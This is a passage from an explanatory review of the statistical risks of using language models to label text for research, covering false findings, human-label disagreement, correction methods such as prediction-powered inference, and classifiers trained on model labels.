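Baumann and colleagues found that a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, by picking the right combination of model and prompt. Prompt wording by itself seemed to matter very little, since whether a prompt included examples and whether it was detailed or brief accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain. But they could explain only about 15% of the variation, and any benefit that a prompt has through better labels counts towards the F1 score instead.

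These figures count every kind of labelling error, including misread definitions and random mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how often inherited associations mislead researchers. The test is also strict, since it counts a wrong conclusion even when the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's give 0.051. False findings were most common near this 0.05 threshold.

The newest models in the study, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, are now far behind the best models. Later results are narrower but not reassuring. With samples of 10,000 to 100,000 news comments, labels from Haiku 5.5 and from the crowd led to different conclusions 70% to 100% of the time about whether toxicity rises with reply depth. This isn't a general error rate, because it covers only one question, on which Haiku has a known weakness.

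Yang and Wang repeated two published studies with eight models, mostly from 2025. In a trial of reading lessons in American schools, human scoring of pupils' essays had given an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Scores from all eight models also gave positive effects, but smaller ones, from 0.19 to 0.35. Random scoring errors could explain some of the difference, because they dilute effects measured in standard deviations. The other study asked whether Russian state television mentions officials more in connection with good economic news than bad. Human coders had found that it does, but labels from two of the eight models supported the opposite conclusion. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that a researcher who changes models partway through a project could reverse a finding without changing the analysis.

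### Whether a disagreement is an error

All these studies treat human labels as the truth. Nakamura and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. They compared 13 models with three human coders and found similar levels of agreement. If careful people disagree about a text as often as a model disagrees with them, a mismatch could mean that the model is wrong, the coder is wrong, or the text has no single right label.

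Their main evidence is that the same texts divide people and models. They measured disagreement among the models by

$$2p(1 - p),$$

where *p* is the share of models that apply the label. The result is zero when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the tasks with better human agreement, the average was 0.075 for texts on which the three coders agreed and 0.250 for texts that divided them. Specialists had the same difficulty. On 40 texts from two of the studies, they agreed with one another 93% of the time when the models also agreed, but only 60% when the models didn't.

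Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three coders less than the models did. The researchers conclude that there is "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding" over good models on quality alone.

Baumann and colleagues recommend collecting as many expert labels as possible, so the practical advice conflicts. The studies also seem to disagree about whether agreement among people is a useful guide to how well models will perform. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well people agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions. But Nakamura and colleagues found that models agree less with people on tasks where people agree less with each other.

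Differences in method may explain much of this. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, to get reliable reference labels. Agreement was therefore perfect in most tasks where they could measure it, which left little variation from which to detect a correlation. They also measured conclusions, while Nakamura and colleagues mainly measured labels.

The central findings are compatible, because good agreement doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. The model in the smart-lock example has a kappa of 0.77 with the true labels, which would count as good agreement between two people, but it still gets the comparison backwards. A sample of 100 reviews, the number Nakamura and colleagues used for each task, would contain about two of the model's 20 false labels. However, the 31% would be less alarming if labels from a second team of human coders also changed many of the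 conclusions.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two explanations. Two new people label a sample with the same instructions as the model, and their systematic errors provide an estimate of how much error comes from the task itself. New coders would seldom add "noise" to a review that only praises a lock, so those 20 labels would be attributed to the model.

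For texts with no single right label, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If *Aᵢ* is 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 for a clear one, and *Ŷᵢ* is the label (1 or 0) of text *i*, the true share lies between

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1 - A_i)\hat{Y}_i \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[(1 - A_i)\hat{Y}_i + A_i\big].$$

If 45 of 1,000 reviews clearly concern noise and another ten might, the share about noise is between 4.5% and 5.5%. Such a range can be too wide to be useful. In a study of which countries present climate change as a security threat at the United Nations, the researchers considered 24 of 200 passages ambiguous, and choosing different defensible labels for them could reverse the result.

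In this simple form, the method assumes that the labels of clear texts are right, so it would miss the smart-lock error. In a fuller version, researchers check a random sample and correct the model's mistakes on clear texts. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also rely on human judgement for clear texts, and their main disagreement with Baumann and colleagues is about contested ones.

### Correcting with a human-labelled sample

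Statisticians have developed several ways to use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of model labels. The best known are prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. In outline, the analyst has people label a random sample, measures how the model's labels differ from theirs, and subtracts the difference from the full result. Each text gets an adjusted label

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i),$$

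where *Ŷᵢ* is the model's label, *Yᵢ* is the human one, *Sᵢ* is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 if not, and π*ᵢ* is the probability that the text was chosen for checking.

Suppose the firm checks a random fifth of its 1,000 reviews, so each error it finds counts five times. On average, it will check four of the 20 false labels. Each of those four labels becomes 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4, while the 16 unchecked ones stay at 1. The total for the smart-lock reviews is 16 − 16 = 0, which is correct. Of the five noise reviews that the model missed, the firm will check one on average, and that review's adjusted label is 5. Adding the 45 that the model found gives 50, so the estimated share is 5%.

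The correction works however the model is biased, provided that the analyst knows each text's probability of being checked and no probability is zero. It also requires human labels that the analyst would accept as correct. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that if analysts have a good answer to how they would label the texts with unlimited resources, a small sample labelled that way is enough to correct the rest. Without this correction, they found that the choice of model and prompt could change the size, sign and significance of results in finance and political economy.

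The result is right on average but varies by chance from sample to sample. If the firm checks only two of the 20 false labels, the adjusted total for the smart-lock reviews is 18 − 8 = 10, and a tenth of them will still seem to concern noise. If it checks six, the total is −10. A confidence interval that accounts for this variation will be wide, so the firm will miss some real differences.

Baumann and colleagues found that one correction method reduced the rate of false findings to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, whereas mixing human and model labels left it at 30% to 38%. But corrected analyses missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than uncorrected ones.

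Researchers disagree about whether the model's labels are then worth using. Ludwig and colleagues report that corrected estimates are often more precise than estimates from the human labels alone. In the example, the standard error for the overall share of noise reviews is about 28% smaller than it would be with the same 200 human labels and no model. Baumann and colleagues found that ignoring the model was better on average. Using 1,000 human labels alone, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, fewer than with any method that used model labels. Whether the model's labels help a given project depends mostly on how well the model predicts the human labels. A low rate of false findings isn't enough to judge a method by, because a sample of 100 texts rarely shows any significant difference.

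Analysts can get more from the same number of human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that results depend on whether analysts keep the model's probability for each category or only its top choice. Analysts can also choose which texts to check. Checking all 100 smart-lock reviews would remove the uncertainty about them, but the firm would first have to suspect a problem with those reviews. Yue and Vance automated this choice with a method that favours comments with a strong effect on the result and labels that are hard to predict. In simulations, its confidence intervals were about three quarters as wide as those of design-based supervised learning, and 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend.

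### When the human labels are wrong

A correction can only move the result towards what the human coders would have found. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines what happens when they are unreliable, using 10,489 television advertisements. Two people often disagree about whether an advertisement tells a story. If a researcher uses such labels to explain an outcome such as sales, random errors in them weaken the apparent effect:

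$$\beta_{\text{human}} = \rho\,\beta$$

Here β is the true effect and ρ is the reliability of the human labels, from 0 to 1. If the true effect is 10 and the reliability is 0.6, the corrected estimate settles at 6. Checking more advertisements makes the estimate more precise but brings it no closer to 10. The model's uncorrected estimate was sometimes closer to the true effect, especially for the features people disagreed about most.

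The proposed remedy is a second human rater whose errors are independent of the first's. This deals with careless errors but not with mistakes both raters share. If the firm's coders also tick "noise" for the same 20 reviews, *Yᵢ* equals *Ŷᵢ* for each one and the correction changes nothing.

Nakamura and colleagues instead object that the correction assumes every text has one right label. In the United Nations study, the corrected estimate was much more precise than their range, but they consider that precision misleading because it depends on forcing a label on every ambiguous passage.

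*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) also shows a way to work without trusted labels, by combining at least three imperfect sets that can come from people, models or both. Such methods generally compare where the labellers agree and disagree, so they are least suited to errors that all the labellers make. Since different language models often give the same wrong answer, relying on three of them to detect an inherited association would be risky.

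### Classifiers trained on model labels

Running a large model on millions of texts is expensive, so firms and researchers often have it label a few thousand and train a smaller, cheaper classifier on those labels. The smaller classifier learns the larger model's mistakes along with its correct labels.

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained RoBERTa on human labels and on labels from two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy over five training runs, always measured against human labels.

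| Source of training labels | Film reviews | Product categories | Party manifestos | Offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8% | 96.3% | 83.6% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 93.3% | 66.1% | 66.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 93.0% | 92.7% | 71.5% | 83.9% |

The drop from 96% to 66% on product categories is the most striking result, but it reflects the smallest labeller more than the practice in general, since the 7-billion-parameter version closed most of the gap. A much stronger current model would probably do even better, as Lu and Smith acknowledge. But greater size didn't help on the offensive tweets, where labels from the larger version gave worse results than labels from the smaller one.

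Both the labellers and the classifiers trained on their labels did worst on rare categories. The classifiers were also less stable than those trained on human labels. When Lu and Smith repeated the training on the manifestos, 82% of the predictions stayed the same across all five runs with human labels, but only 30% did with labels from the larger Qwen.

Adding more texts doesn't solve the problem. Lu and Smith split a classifier's expected error into two parts:

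$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *P* stands for the true probabilities of the labels given the text, *P*ₛ for those of the model that supplied the labels, and *P̂* for those the classifier learns. Training on more texts brings the classifier closer to the model that labelled them, which reduces the second part. The first part stays the same, so accuracy stops improving early.

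The firm's labels would pass on the smart-lock error in this way. "Smart lock" appears in 20 of the 65 reviews labelled "noise" and in 80 of the other 935, so it is 3.6 times as common in the reviews labelled "noise". With correct labels, none of those reviews would contain it. A classifier trained on the model's labels would therefore be likely to learn to treat the phrase as a sign of noise, much like the classifiers in experiments with a planted correlation. Its input would also contain no codebook to counter that association.

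Lu and Smith tried two remedies with the larger Qwen. Replacing its least certain labels with human ones didn't help on product categories, where accuracy was 91.8%. They also asked for each label several times, with different examples in the prompt, and used a human label wherever the answers differed. This raised accuracy to 95.1% on products and 81.6% on manifestos, though part of that gain comes from having more human labels. Both remedies depend on the model being uncertain or inconsistent, so they would miss a consistent smart-lock error.
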